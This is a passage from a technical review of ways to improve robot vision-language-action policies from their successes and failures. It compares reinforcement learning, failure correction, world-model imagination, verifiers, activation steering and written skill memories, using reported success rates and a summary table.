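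A policy gradient's main advantage over filtering comes from using fresh attempts, so the policy can keep improving after repeated training on one batch of successes would stop helping. Collecting fresh attempts is practical in a simulator, where they require few resources, run in parallel and reset automatically. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have had success with reinforcement learning for VLAs in simulators. Their examples include $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, a 2025 method for policies that use flow matching.

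On real robots, PPO has done badly in both available comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered success from 35% to 10% on brick sorting and on box closing, and left backpack packing almost unchanged (30% before, 35% after). In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a version of PPO trained on the laundry recordings stayed stable only with a very tight limit on each update, and then barely did better than fine-tuning with demonstrations. But PPO was learning there from recordings made by other policies, the setting it suits least, and the team had to approximate the action probabilities because the policy uses flow matching. These results are a good reason not to run PPO on a small batch of real attempts, but they don't count against using it in a good simulator.

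### Turning a failure into a correction

A negative weight trains the policy to avoid an action but doesn't provide a better one. *Learning from Failure* tries to find one without a human expert, using Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC). For each state in a failed attempt, DGAC searches the successful recordings for a state with similar progress and a similar camera image. The policy then generates several candidate actions by blending what it would do in each of the two states. A dynamics model predicts the result of each candidate, and a value model picks the most promising. That action replaces the one that failed, and the policy trains on it alongside the successes.

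Both models learned first from about a million video samples of people handling objects, and then from about 400 robot attempts that took three hours to collect. For each task, the policy started from 25 demonstrations and practised for two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and labelled outcomes but never corrected the robot. On five tasks with a mobile robot, average success rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two. Across all seven tasks, including two on a different arm, the average rose from 40.0% to 81.0%.

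The most useful comparison for filtering used $\pi_{0.5}$ as the policy. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations gave a success rate of 62.7%. Adding only the recorded actions that the value model rated highly gave 68.0%, and adding DGAC's corrections gave 88.0%. Adding highly rated actions was the study's closest method to filtered behaviour cloning, although it selects actions rather than whole attempts. With 75 trials per figure, its 5.3-point gain over demonstrations could be due to chance. The further 20-point gain from corrections has a 95% interval of about 7 to 33 points.

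Chen and colleagues also held their own policy's practice attempts fixed and changed only how they built the training targets for failed states.

| Target for failed states | Success |
|---|---|
| No correction | 62.7% |
| Action copied from a similar successful state | 58.7% |
| Imagined attempts by the current policy, filtered by predicted value | 70.7% |
| DGAC candidate chosen at random | 52.0% |
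| DGAC candidate with the lowest predicted value | 48.0% |
| DGAC candidate with the highest predicted value | 85.3% |

A bad correction is worse than none, so the method depends on how well the models rank the candidates. The team tested the ranking by returning the robot to 30 failed states and executing one candidate before letting the policy continue. The robot recovered 19 times with the top-ranked candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest-ranked.

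DGAC works best on near misses. Among 37 failures that the team classified by hand, all 14 small deviations produced usable corrections, but only 10 of 15 larger ones did, because few successes looked similar enough. Three of the eight failures that nothing could have saved also produced corrections, and these bad examples made up about 7% of all corrections. The method therefore adds examples for difficult states that appear in few successes, but only where some success passed through a similar state.

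### Advantages computed in imagination

RISE replaces most of the practice with a world model. *VLAW* simulates whole attempts and keeps the successful ones, while RISE simulates only a short sequence of actions, at most twice in a row, and scores the result. Keeping the simulations short avoids the errors that build up in long generated videos.

Training begins with real data: demonstrations, successes, failures and some human corrections. From a recorded starting image, the policy proposes $H$ actions and the world model generates the images that would follow. A value model, which has learned from both successes and failures, then computes

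$$A=\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}V(\hat o_{t+k})-V(o_t),$$

the average predicted progress over the sequence minus the progress at the start. The policy trains on the actions with this score as a label, much as in RECAP, so a poor action teaches it what a low score looks like.

| Task | $\pi_{0.5}$ | With PPO | With RECAP | With RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks on a conveyor belt | 35% | 10% | 50% | 85% |
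| Packing a backpack | 30% | 35% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 10% | 60% | 95% |

If each figure comes from 20 trials, chance alone would be unlikely to produce any of the three gaps between RISE and RECAP. The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain, since the full method succeeded at brick sorting 70% of the time instead of 85% in separate tests of the design. In those tests, success was 35% without imagined data and 40% when the policy imagined only one step ahead from real images. Letting it continue from imagined images raised success from 40% to 70%.

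Real data is still essential. In another brick-sorting test, the success rate peaked at 50% when real recordings made up 60% of the training mix. It was 5% when they made up 10% of the mix, and 30% when they made up 90%.

The world model also takes a lot of computing to train. Its general training took 16 GPUs about a week, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours. Training the world model and value model for each new task then took about 770 more GPU-hours, nearly four times as many as the average RECAP round. As with imagined successes, a missed grasp can be rewarded if the video does not follow the actions. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on the mobile robot, RISE reached 76.0% and DGAC 85.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

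### Choosing among actions with a verifier

A team can also improve behaviour without changing the policy. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (Attarian, Vyse and colleagues, 2026) introduces UF-OPS, which trains a small network, the verifier, to predict from an observation and an action whether the attempt will succeed. The verifier learns from the successes and failures that any team collects when it tests a policy. At each decision, the policy proposes ten actions and the robot carries out the one the verifier scores highest.

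In the bottle example, ten proposed grips have a 65% chance of including at least one wrap. A perfect verifier raises the success rate from 38% to about 70%, compared with 48.4% after one ideal round of cloning. The verifier still can't select the scoop from below, because the policy never proposes it.

On five real tasks with two arms, a verifier trained on 60 attempts per task raised success by 25 to 80 percentage points, or 49 on average. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the team had limited how far the objects' starting positions varied. Harder settings took more data, and the team collected 3,000 attempts per task on eleven simulated tasks that $\pi_{0.5}$ had not trained on. Using the verifier to choose among ten actions raised average success on these tasks from 25.5% to 56.3%. A second version, which uses the verifier to nudge each action while the policy is still generating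 it, reached 75.3%.

A verifier doesn't transfer reliably between policies. When Attarian and colleagues trained a verifier on one policy's attempts and used it with another policy on the same task, they saw no clear gain, and in one case nudging cut success from 56.6% to 13.6%. The verifier therefore needs to be retrained on new attempts each time the policy changes.

The policy must also propose different actions so that there is something to choose from. Some single-task policies had become almost deterministic, so the team stopped their training early to keep some variety. A policy whose actions have become less varied over many rounds of filtering would be a poor candidate for the same reason.

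Attarian and colleagues also compared UF-OPS with DSRL, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the random noise from which a frozen policy generates its actions. With about 6,000 simulated attempts at passing a hammer between two arms, DSRL lowered success from 56.6% to 24.8%, while the best version of UF-OPS raised it to 66.9%. But on the eleven tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, DSRL matched and then beat UF-OPS with fewer attempts. DSRL collects new attempts as it learns, whereas UF-OPS trains its verifier on a fixed batch.

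### Steering the network's activations

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, intervene inside the policy. As a network computes an action, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. COAST records these during 15 attempts per task and computes one filter from the successes and another from the failures:

$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

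$R$ is the covariance of the activations and $\alpha$ sets how much the filter lets through. Directions in which the activations vary a lot pass almost unchanged, and the rest shrink towards zero. COAST then combines the two filters to keep directions that vary a lot in successes but not in failures. If the success filter passes 90% of some direction and the failure filter 20%, the combined filter passes 73%. If both pass 90%, it passes only 10%, because that direction doesn't distinguish the outcomes. During a task, COAST replaces the policy's activations with a blend of the original and filtered versions. The calculation needs no gradient training.

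The study directly compares the method with supervised fine-tuning, using a LoRA adapter and the same 15 attempts. The table shows average success in simulation for the version that applies one fixed filter throughout.

| Policy and tasks | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered, successes only | Steered, successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, ten long LIBERO tasks | 43% | 40% | 63% | 76% |
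| $\pi_{0.5}$, seven kitchen tasks | 40% | 31% | 56% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, seven kitchen tasks | 59% | 50% | 73% | 75% |

Fine-tuning made all three policies worse, which Miao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But this was a harsh test of filtered behaviour cloning, because at a success rate of 43%, 15 attempts include only six or seven successes. If the failures stayed in the training data, the policy was also learning to copy them. The result shows that steering can work with far less data than fine-tuning needs, but not that it would outperform fine-tuning on a few hundred successes.

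Miao and colleagues conclude that using both failures and successes is consistently better than using successes alone. Their results support this on the LIBERO tasks, where adding failures gained 13 points, but the difference in the kitchens was negligible. They also used an early checkpoint of the LIBERO policy, because a fully trained one would have failed too rarely. On three real tasks, with 15 trials each, steering raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by about 40 points on average.

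### A written memory of past failures

*ReTrace* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stores what it learns as text. A general-purpose model controls the robot arm directly. After a failed attempt, the same model reviews the recording to look for the decision that caused the failure, which may have come much earlier. It then proposes a specific change, tests it in the next attempt and compares the two recordings. The model adds helpful changes to a written skill and includes the unhelpful ones as warnings.

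When the robot tried to insert a plug, for example, it grasped and lifted the plug, but its wrist camera would have hit something during insertion. The model traced this to the grasp angle and tilted the gripper by 0.5 radians on the next attempt. That helped but was not enough, so it increased the tilt to 0.9 radians, and the third attempt succeeded. Filtered behaviour cloning would have had no successful attempt to train on until then.

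GPT-6 Astra wrote the skills at its high reasoning setting, then used them at its low setting in ten trials per task. Success rose from 0% to 80% at plug insertion and from 0% to 100% at pouring a ball from a scoop. Without the skills, the model's success rates at the high setting were only 10% and 20%, so the skills mattered more than extra reasoning. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, went from 0% to 90% on pouring but only to 10% on plug insertion.

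Text can record where to grasp and at what angle, but it can't give a model finer control than it already has. Yu and colleagues also start every attempt with the robot in the same position, and a precise instruction such as "tilt by 0.9 radians" may not work with a different plug or socket.

### What remains when the extra parts are gone

DAgger, RECAP, policy gradients, DGAC and RISE all change the policy's weights. Once training ends, the policy runs without the value function, the world model or the operator. A RECAP policy still needs the positive label in its input, but this takes no extra computing.

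With UF-OPS and COAST, the improvement lasts only while the verifier or the filter is running. Steering therefore can't erase anything the policy has learned, and a team can undo it at once. ReTrace's skill is a file that people can read, correct and give to another model, but the underlying model still fails without it.

Steering can also supply successes for filtering. At a 38% success rate, collecting twenty successes takes about 53 attempts. Steering with the perfect verifier would reduce that to about 29, and training on those successes would make some of the improvement permanent. CoachSI and PLD already do this, with a coach or a small expert in place of the verifier.

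| Method | Signal | Use of failures | Human effort | Robot time | Main risk | Prefer it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered behaviour cloning | One success label per attempt | Discards them | Labels and resets | Depends on success rate; 28 to 82 attempts for twenty grocery successes | False acceptances and loss of variety | The policy succeeds fairly often and the team wants a simple update |
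| DAgger | Corrective actions | Operator shows the way out | Constant skilled supervision | Supervised attempts | Inconsistent corrections | The robot makes large mistakes it can't escape |
| RECAP | Estimated advantage of each action | Trains on them with a negative label | Labels, resets and optional corrections | 300 to 960 attempts per round | Errors in the value function | Speed matters and hundreds of attempts are available |
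| PPO or GRPO | Reward relative to a baseline | Lowers the probability of their actions | Building a simulator and reward | Often thousands of fresh attempts | Instability with little or old data | A good simulator exists |
| DGAC | Predicted result of alternative actions | Replaces the failed action | Labels and resets | 40 attempts per task, plus three hours of general practice | Wrong corrections | Most failures are near misses |
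| RISE | Predicted progress in generated video | Trains the value model; low scores mark poor actions | Collecting the initial data, with some corrections | None during imagined practice | A world model that does not follow actions | Computing is cheaper than robot time |
| UF-OPS | Predicted success of each proposed action | Trains the verifier | Labels and resets | 60 attempts per real task, thousands in harder simulated tests | A verifier that no longer fits the policy | The policy's weights must stay fixed and its actions vary |
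| COAST | Activations from successes and failures | Filters out what they share with successes | Labels and resets | 15 attempts per task | Filtering out something the task needs | Data is too scarce for fine-tuning and the team can access the network |
| ReTrace | Written diagnosis of each failure | Traces them to an earlier decision | Resets | Two or three attempts in the published examples | A wrong diagnosis or a rule that does not generalise | A general model has the motor control but makes the wrong choice |
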